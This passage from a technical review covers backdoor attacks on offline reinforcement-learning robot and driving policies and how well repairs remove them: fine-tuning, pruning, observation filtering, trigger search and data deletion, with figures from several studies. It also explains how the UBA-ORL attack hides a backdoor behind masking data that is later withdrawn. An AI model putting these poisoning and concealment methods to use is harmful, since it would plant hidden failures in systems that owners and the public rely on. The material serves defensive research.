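Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their agents for a tenth as long as the original training. They used the clean originals of the records that BAFFLE had replaced (200,000 transitions on Hopper). They then showed the agents the trigger at every 20th step. The returns below are averages over the nine agents on each task.

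| Task | Clean return | Triggered return before fine-tuning | Change in triggered return after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,797 | 1,704 | +3.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,848 | 2,934 | +8.1% |
| Walker2d | 2,172 | 1,613 | −0.9% |
| CARLA | 168 | 129 | +1.2% |

On HalfCheetah, the 8.1% rise from 2,934 is about 240 points, roughly a quarter of the loss caused by the trigger. On Hopper, fine-tuning recovered about a twentieth of the loss. The test used only isolated triggers, so its results don't cover 20-step bursts, which had done far more damage on the robots.

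Dai and colleagues fine-tuned one HalfCheetah decision transformer that was backdoored to apply full torque to every joint. They trained it on ten clean trajectories for 10,000 steps, a tenth of the original training. The attack success rate fell to 0.040, and the policy kept 0.917 of its normal return.

However, Dai and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned policy's output was still close to the target action when the trigger appeared. If the tolerance in their success measure were 0.1, a policy that put a torque of 0.85 on all six joints would have a success rate of 0, even though it would push the robot almost as hard as before. They don't report the fine-tuned policy's return with the trigger present, so the backdoor may still have been harmful.

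This difference in measurement could account for much of the conflict. Gong and colleagues measured whether the trigger still lowered the return, while Dai and colleagues measured whether it still produced one exact action. If fine-tuning only made the triggered action less precise, it would count as a failed defense under the first measure but a successful one under the second.

A backdoor may also be easier to remove if it was added in a brief edit than if the network learned it alongside walking. BAFFLE's poisoned data was in the log throughout training, while TrojanTO edits a finished policy using ten trajectories. In Dai and colleagues' Hopper setting, the phase that alternates between optimizing the trigger and the weights lasts 10,000 steps, as long as the later repair on HalfCheetah.

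The length of fine-tuning is a poor explanation for the difference, since both teams fine-tuned for a tenth of the original training. A lack of clean data doesn't explain BAFFLE's survival either, because on HalfCheetah Gong and colleagues had 100,000 clean transitions and Dai and colleagues had about 10,000. The decision transformer's architecture could have helped fine-tuning weaken the backdoor, because the model also receives its own recent actions. Fine-tuning on clean trajectories may teach it to rely more on those actions, which are normal when a single trigger arrives. Nobody has fine-tuned a BAFFLE policy and a TrojanTO policy on the same data and reported both measures, which would separate these explanations.

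### Fine-tuning in the simulator

An owner with a simulator could continue training a poisoned offline policy online, but as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this. The nearest evidence comes from policies that were backdoored during online training. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues trained such policies for another million steps on Acrobot, a two-link swing-up task, and another five million on Pendulum. The attack success rate fell gradually, but the backdoor never disappeared. Super-fine-tuning, a variant that changes the learning rate during fine-tuning, lowered the success rate less than ordinary fine-tuning did and damaged normal performance.

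Online training doesn't by itself fill the gap in the clean data, because the trigger doesn't appear in the simulator unless somebody puts it there. If the owner has a candidate trigger, the repair can become much more direct:

minimise Σ (π(s) − a)² + Σ (π(g(s)) − a)²

where a is the sensible action and g(s) is the state with the trigger written over it. In the simplified policy above, t(s) is now 1 in the second sum, so the error pushes b from −1.42 towards 0.

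Several repairs depend on finding a trigger first. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the trigger and then removes the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, 2025) uses reconstructed triggers to repair vision models after an unknown attack. A single search can fail. In the two-player games of *PolicyCleanse*, the search found the trigger with a probability of at least 11.6% for a four-legged robot and 36.6% for a humanoid, and never found one in a clean agent. At 11.6%, twenty independent searches would have about a 90% chance of finding the trigger at least once.

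### Pruning

Pruning is based on the idea that a backdoor occupies particular neurons. Dai and colleagues tested two versions against TrojanTO, one of which removes the neurons with the smallest weights. Averaged over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the attack still succeeded every time at every pruning rate from 1% to 20%. At 20%, the policy kept only 0.290 of its normal return, down from 0.802.

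The other version of pruning removes the neurons whose activations differ most between clean and triggered inputs, so the owner must already know the trigger. Removing 2% of neurons lowered the attack success rate from 1.000 to 0.667 and the policy's return from 0.882 to 0.760 of normal. Removing 20% lowered the two figures to 0.333 and 0.379. The success rates are averages over three robots, and values of two thirds and one third suggest that pruning removed the backdoor completely on some robots and not at all on others.

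Small changes in these figures mean little, because the policies' normal performance before pruning ranges from 0.628 to 0.882 across the rows of the same experiment. That performance should not depend on the pruning rate applied afterward.

### Filtering the observations

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy alone and change what it receives. Their method works as follows:

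1. Run the suspect policy in an environment known to be free of triggers, and collect n states.
2. Calculate how the readings vary together, and find the directions in which they vary most.
3. Keep the top d directions, which span what they call the safe subspace.
4. In use, remove everything outside that subspace from each observation before passing it to the policy.

Suppose two readings are always equal in clean data, so every clean state lies on a diagonal line. If an attacker changes (2, 2) to (3, 1), the state moves perpendicular to the line, and projecting it onto the line restores (2, 2). If the attacker changes only the first reading, giving (3, 2), the state also moves partly along the line. The projection then gives (2.5, 2.5), so both readings are still 0.5 too high when they reach the policy.

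The guarantee covers only the first case. It assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, that clean states are bounded there, and that the policy's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. The policy must also perform optimally when no trigger appears. Then, with enough clean samples and with high probability, the filtered policy under attack loses at most

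L / (1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

compared with the optimal policy. D is the number of readings, the λs are the variances of the clean states in the discarded directions, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 100. If L is 1 and the square root is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 100, the maximum possible. The bound is therefore useful only when clean states hardly vary in the discarded directions.

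One of the tests by Bharti and colleagues fits that condition exactly. In an Atari boxing game, the policy observes 32 bytes of the console's memory, and the trigger sets a byte that is otherwise always zero to 255. The filter restored normal performance there, and it also removed a white square from the corner of the screen in Breakout. Performance suffered when d was too small, because the filter discarded useful information, and when d was too large, because it let the trigger through. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports a later test on Breakout in which the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks. The filter let this trigger through and took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

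### How the filter did on the robots

Gong and colleagues applied this filter to eight of their nine kinds of agent, again with BAFFLE's trigger at every 20th step. For each task, the table shows the total performance the eight agents lost to the trigger and how much of it the filter restored.

| Task | Return lost to the trigger | Restored by the filter | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8,412 | 1,311 | 16% |
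| HalfCheetah | 7,267 | 1,519 | 21% |
| Walker2d | 4,629 | 558 | 12% |
| CARLA | 326 | 197 | 60% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CARLA's white patch is foreign to the images, while the robots' trigger consists of median velocities, which are within the normal range. Results for individual agents vary widely. With the filter, behaviour cloning's return on Hopper rose from 911 to 1,502, against a clean return of 3,544. CQL's return on HalfCheetah barely changed, from 4,016 to 4,001, against a clean 4,700. BEAR on HalfCheetah recovered almost completely, from 3,090 to 4,021 against 4,100, but behaviour cloning on the same task fell from 3,168 to 2,964.

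Dai and colleagues got a much worse result on TrojanTO. The filter cut the attack success rate from 1.000 to between 0 and 0.333, but the policies kept at most 0.161 of their normal return, so they could no longer walk. Dai and colleagues suggest that the safe-subspace assumption fails when states are continuous. Their choice of d is another likely cause, since they kept 5, 8 or 10 directions and HalfCheetah and Walker2d have 17 readings. Giving the filter more clean trajectories didn't help.

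The scale of the readings can make this worse. Hopper has to stay nearly upright, so its torso's angle varies little, while joint velocities vary by several units. A filter that keeps the directions with the greatest variance may discard the angle, which the robot needs for balance. Dividing each reading by its standard deviation first would reduce this problem.

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how the filter fails. Their policies control a mobile network from 160 standardised measurements, and they planted backdoors modelled on TrojDRL, SleeperNets and two other online attacks, BadRL and Q-Incept. When they confined the trigger to the discarded directions, the filter recovered all of the lost return, as the mathematics requires. They then let the trigger alter the measurements that the policy relies on:

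| Attack | Share of the trigger's size outside the safe subspace | Return recovered by the filter | Return recovered by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Uddin and colleagues trained the autoencoder on clean observations only. The network compresses each observation to 24 numbers and rebuilds it. Unlike a projection, it can learn curved relations between readings, so it may suit walking robots better, but nobody appears to have tried it against BAFFLE.

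The filter also needs trigger-free data to estimate the subspace. When a tenth of the observations used for the estimate contained the trigger, recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0%. BAFFLE poisons a tenth of the log, so the filter could fail in the same way if an owner estimates the subspace from the suspect log.

### What to try first

An owner with plenty of trusted data should consider discarding the policy and training a new one. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned with 200,000 clean Hopper transitions, which is about as many as D4RL's whole medium-replay log for that robot and enough to train a new policy. If the trusted data is too scarce, or the owner has only the policy, fine-tuning is the best first repair. It takes little compute, needs no knowledge of the trigger, and did little harm to normal performance in the test on TrojanTO. It should be combined with other repairs, because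 BAFFLE's backdoors persisted after fine-tuning.

The next step is to search for a trigger and fine-tune on triggered states paired with sensible actions. If the search finds nothing, a filter can run on the fine-tuned policy's inputs, with d as large as the variances allow and a check that the clean return is preserved. Pruning is the weakest of the options. Someone who still has the log could instead train separate policies on separate parts of it and let them vote, as *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues) does to certify robustness to poisoned trajectories. Deleting suspect records from a trained policy is also risky, because Wang and colleagues designed a backdoor that deletion activates.

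A good clean return after the repair shows only that the repair did not harm normal performance. If the owner knows the trigger or has reconstructed it, they can run the same checks as for any reported backdoor, using both isolated triggers and the 20-step burst. It also helps to measure, before and after the repair, how far the policy's actions move when the trigger is added to the same clean states. An exact-match success rate would count the attack as failed even if the triggered torque had fallen only from 1.00 to 0.85.

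An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't directly test whether a repair has removed a backdoor from the suspect policy, but can test the repair method on another policy. In the simulator, the owner can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a separate policy of the same type, apply the identical repair and check whether the trigger still works. If it does, the repair has probably not removed any backdoor in the suspect policy either. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the repair worked on the suspect policy, because the real backdoor may use a trigger closer to normal data or may have been trained in for longer.

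## What happens when data is deleted after training

An owner may delete training records because someone has found that they are poisoned or because a contributor has withdrawn them. Deleting records from the log does not change a policy that has already learned from them, so the owner also has to change the policy. Removing the influence of poisoned records could repair the policy, but removing the influence of harmless-looking ones can make a backdoor stronger, as Wang and colleagues showed with UBA-ORL in September 2026.

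### Exact and approximate deletion

Exact deletion means training a new policy from scratch on the remaining records. Approximate deletion, which is much faster, adjusts the existing policy so that it behaves roughly as a retrained one would.

*Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) describes an approximate way to make an online agent forget a whole environment. The method alters that environment, for example by adding fake obstacles, and retrains the agent there. An offline learner has no environment to alter. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first practical method for making an offline policy forget chosen trajectories. Its lead author, Chen Gong, also led the work on BAFFLE.

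TrajDeleter treats a trajectory as forgotten if the policy does worse in its states. It has two phases:

1. **Forgetting (8,000 steps).** The policy changes to maximise

   average Q(s, π(s)) over the remaining data − λ · average Q(s, π(s)) over the deleted data

   with λ = 1. The second term pushes the policy towards actions that the value network rates poorly in the deleted trajectories' states, and the first preserves its performance elsewhere. The value network keeps training on both sets of data.
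2. **Convergence training (2,000 steps).** The value network moves back towards the original network's estimates on the remaining data, and the policy follows it. Without this phase, the average return on Hopper was about 1,300 points lower.

The 10,000 steps took a little over three minutes on each robot, compared with 199 to 223 minutes for the million steps of full retraining.

Gong and colleagues adapt ORL-AUDITOR, the dataset audit described earlier, to check whether a policy has forgotten a trajectory. Instead of training comparison policies from scratch, they fine-tune several copies of the original policy on the full log. If the altered policy's value estimates along the trajectory fall outside the spread of the copies' estimates, they count the trajectory as forgotten.

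The experiments covered six algorithms on the medium-expert logs of the three walking robots, with 1% or 5% of the data deleted. The table shows the share of deleted trajectories that the check still detected.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% |

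The paper's text reports 44.2% for fine-tuning on HalfCheetah, but its detailed results average 49.2%. TrajDeleter's policies also performed well, with average returns 1% to 4% higher than those of the retrained policies.

The check recognised only about 80% of the trajectories that a policy had trained on, so about a fifth would look forgotten even if nothing had been deleted. Gong and colleagues concede that poor performance in a trajectory's states does not prove that the policy has forgotten it.

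### Deletion as a repair

If the owner identifies every poisoned record, retraining without them produces a clean agent. BAFFLE scatters its poisoned records through nearly every trajectory in the log, so deleting whole trajectories would leave almost no data. The owner would have to remove individual transitions, which CQL, IQL and TD3+BC can tolerate because they learn from separate transitions.

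Retraining can fail to remove a backdoor if some of the poisoned data remains. In tests outside reinforcement learning, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that retraining failed to remove the effects of manipulating 1% of the training data, even when the owner knew 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poison plants the trigger again in the new model. An owner who found and deleted 80% of BAFFLE's 200,000 poisoned Hopper records would still have 40,000, about 2.2% of the remaining log. No experiment shows that this is too little to plant a backdoor.

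An approximate method can do better than retraining here because it can use the identified poison to find and weaken the backdoor in the existing network. In the same tests, Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated data identified, but it lowered overall accuracy and failed completely against a different kind of manipulation. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods degrade rapidly once the identified share falls below 80%. *MUBox* (2025) reports that even when the owner has identified all the poison, the results of deletion vary significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

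The only test of this kind of repair on offline policies used poisoned data without a trigger. Gong and colleagues changed the actions in some trajectories to 1.5 times their mean value, then removed those trajectories with TrajDeleter. The returns below are averaged over poison rates of 1% and 5% of trajectories.

| Task | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data | After TrajDeleter |
|---|---|---|---|
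| Hopper | 3,357 | 2,114 | 3,360 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,761 | 5,359 | 5,854 |
| Walker2d | 3,868 | 3,143 | 3,902 |

An ordinary performance test was enough to confirm that the repair worked. Confirming that deletion had removed a backdoor would require a test with the trigger present. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for offline reinforcement learning, although Gong and colleagues suggested deletion as a remedy in the BAFFLE paper. The repair in *PolicyCleanse* is also called unlearning, but it removes no data. It uses the simulator to find better actions for the triggered states and trains the agent to copy them.

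TrajDeleter's forgetting phase may be a poor fit for backdoors. The value network has learned from the poisoned data to assign a high value to falling when the trigger is present, so the phase would push the policy away from falling and towards actions the network rates poorly. Those actions need not be sensible, so the policy could end up with a different harmful response to the trigger.

### How UBA-ORL hides a backdoor until deletion

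UBA-ORL adapts an idea from other areas of machine learning. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes an attacker who adds both poisoned samples and "mitigation" samples that suppress the backdoor, then gradually asks for the mitigation samples to be deleted.

Wang and colleagues apply this to a service that trains policies on data from many contributors. The attack works as follows:

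1. A contributor supplies two batches of episodes. Every observation in both contains the same trigger, six velocity readings set to high values.
2. The backdoor batch follows BAFFLE's format, with a weak policy's actions and a raised reward.
3. The masking batch pairs the trigger with the original, sensible actions and the same reward.
4. The provider trains a policy on everything. The two batches teach conflicting responses to the trigger, which weakens the backdoor.
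5. The contributor withdraws the masking batch. The provider deletes it and retrains, and only the bad response remains.

For TD3+BC on Hopper, the backdoor batch was 2.5% of episodes and the masking batch 7.5%, so three in four triggered records contained a sensible action. With the torques from the earlier example, a network that minimises squared error would output 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × (−1.00) = 0.07 for the first torque when the trigger appears. After the masking batch is deleted, it would output −1.00. The equal rewards matter because a higher reward in either batch could bias a value-based algorithm towards that batch's actions.

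Wang and colleagues present this competition as an intuition, not a guarantee. The batches come from different episodes, so they share the trigger but not the robot's posture. Each algorithm also resolves the conflict differently.

### Results on six pairs

The experiments covered three algorithms on two tasks, with a 10-step trigger starting at a random point in each of 100 episodes. Each cell gives the figure before deletion, then the figure after deletion and full retraining. The drop is a share of the clean return at the same stage.

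| Task | Algorithm | Clean return | Triggered return | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 3,646 → 3,637 | 3,473 → 2,703 | 4.8% → 25.7% |
| Hopper | BCQ | 3,443 → 3,595 | 2,780 → 1,969 | 19.2% → 45.2% |
| Hopper | IQL | 3,600 → 2,825 | 2,664 → 1,715 | 26.0% → 39.3% |
| Walker2d | TD3+BC | 3,272 → 3,116 | 3,141 → 2,330 | 4.0% → 25.2% |
| Walker2d | BCQ | 1,716 → 2,654 | 1,822 → 1,777 | −6.2% → 33.1% |
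| Walker2d | IQL | 1,712 → 1,438 | 1,494 → 974 | 12.7% → 32.3% |

The average drop rose from 10.1% to 33.5%. The attack is clearest for TD3+BC on Hopper, where the clean return hardly changed and the triggered return fell by 770 points.

The percentage drop in return caused by the trigger grew most for BCQ on Walker2d, by 39.2 percentage points. This happened because the clean return rose by 938 points, while the triggered return barely changed. The new triggered return of 1,777 is higher than the old clean return of 1,716.

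The trigger lowers the new policy's return by 877 points, so the result may still reflect a backdoor. The poisoned data may have damaged ordinary walking, and deleting most of it may have restored normal performance only when the trigger was absent. Alternatively, the first policy may have come from a poor training run, since BCQ's clean return on this dataset also differed widely between the BAFFLE studies. Repeated training runs could distinguish between these explanations.

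The percentage drop can also understate the damage when the clean return falls. For IQL on Hopper, the drop rose by only 13.3 points, partly because the clean return had fallen by 775. The triggered return after deletion was 52.4% below the original clean return. Using the original clean returns as the baseline for all six pairs gives an average drop of 31.6% after deletion, close to the published 33.5%, so the choice of baseline matters much more for individual pairs than for the average.

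### How the schedule changes the result

The 10-step burst is one of six schedules that Wang and colleagues tested. These are the average drops over the six pairs:

| Trigger | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 consecutive steps | 2.2% | 23.1% |
| 10 consecutive steps | 10.1% | 33.5% |
| 20 consecutive steps | 21.4% | 40.6% |
| Every 50th step | 17.9% | 40.2% |
| Every 20th step | 7.6% | 40.9% |
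| Every 10th step | 18.1% | 75.9% |

When the trigger appeared in a 20-step burst, the policies lost a fifth of their return before any data was deleted, so the masking was far from complete. Deletion made almost no difference for IQL on Hopper, which lost 44.6% before and 44.3% after. With a trigger at every 50th step, deletion reduced the loss for TD3+BC on Walker2d from 34.6% to 1.8%, whereas the attacker wants deletion to increase it.

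### Deleting clean trajectories instead

Any retraining on less data could change a policy's response to the trigger. To test this, Wang and colleagues deleted an equal number of randomly chosen clean trajectories and kept both of the attacker's batches. The table shows how many points each policy lost under the 10-step trigger.

| Task | Algorithm | Before deletion | Clean trajectories deleted | Masking batch deleted |
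|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper | IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2d | TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

The trigger lowered scores by an average of 200 points after clean data was deleted and 966 points after the masking batch was deleted. This is good evidence that the masking batch matters, although the difference is modest for IQL on Hopper. The evidence is weaker for frequent triggers, because deleting clean data also led to sizable drops when the trigger appeared every 10th or 20th step.

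The control does not show how much of the loss comes from the backdoor batch. Masking episodes also train the policy to walk while six of its velocity readings are false, and a policy without that training might stumble when the readings change, even if it had never seen a bad action. Showing the trigger to an agent trained on neither batch would settle this, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

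### Deletion with TrajDeleter

Wang and colleagues also used TrajDeleter instead of retraining in three cases. The table compares how much the drop grew, in percentage points, under each method.

| Task | Algorithm | Drop before → after TrajDeleter | Rise with TrajDeleter | Rise with retraining | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 10.8% → 25.1% | 14.4 | 20.9 | 69% |
| Hopper | BCQ | 12.8% → 33.4% | 20.7 | 26.0 | 80% |
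| Walker2d | BCQ | −9.3% → 26.4% | 35.7 | 39.2 | 91% |

The drops before deletion differ by 3 to 6 points from those in the main experiment at the same poison rates, which gives a rough idea of how much the measurements vary. The paper gives no clean returns for these cases, so a shift in the baseline could also be affecting the drops.

Wang and colleagues suggest that TrajDeleter falls short of retraining because some influence of the masking batch remains. But TrajDeleter's forgetting phase could also produce part of the effect. Every state in the masking batch contains the trigger, and the forgetting phase trains the policy to choose poorly rated actions in those states. In principle, that could teach a harmful response to the trigger even if the log held no backdoor episodes. Running TrajDeleter on a log with the masking batch but no backdoor episodes would test this.

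### What the attack requires

Wang and colleagues say the attack works only if the provider can reliably tell the two batches apart and delete one on request while keeping the other. They assume such a service exists and do not claim that privacy law requires one. Their experiments simplify the uploads by overwriting episodes already in the dataset.

The poison rate was chosen separately for each pair of algorithm and task. The two batches together made up 10% of episodes in five pairs and 15% for BCQ on Hopper, and the split between the batches also varied. No single poisoning setup was tested across all the algorithms. The weak policy also used the victim's algorithm and settings, which the threat model assumes the attacker does not know.

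Wang and colleagues treat IQL's 26.0% drop on Hopper before deletion as a failure of concealment if the owner tolerates only a smaller drop. The equal split between masking and backdoor episodes may have contributed, since the other two Hopper attacks used two or three masking episodes for each backdoor episode. It cannot be the whole explanation, because TD3+BC on Walker2d also had an equal split and lost only 4.0%.

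### When to test a policy

A policy needs a new backdoor test after every deletion, before it goes back into use, because a test passed before the deletion is weak evidence about the resulting policy. Checking the clean return is not enough either. Gong and colleagues deleted and relearned the same trajectories up to ten times with TrajDeleter and found that the average return changed by at most 4.0%, but they did not test the policies with a trigger.

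The usual checks on a reported backdoor apply, but the owner should use the same clean agent as the baseline for the tests before and after deletion. An agent trained without any of that contributor's data would be a good choice, because neither batch could have affected it.

The deletion request may also reveal the trigger. In UBA-ORL, all the masking records share the same six readings and the same reward. Before deleting a batch, the provider could check it for such repeats, search the remaining log for the same values, and test any match as a candidate trigger in the simulator. Deleting all of a contributor's data together would also remove the backdoor batch, unless the contributor had uploaded it under another name.

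Nobody has evaluated a defence against UBA-ORL. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* reports two defences that identified requests to delete mitigation samples, but outside reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues recommend auditing a policy's response to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, and leave the design of the audit to future work.
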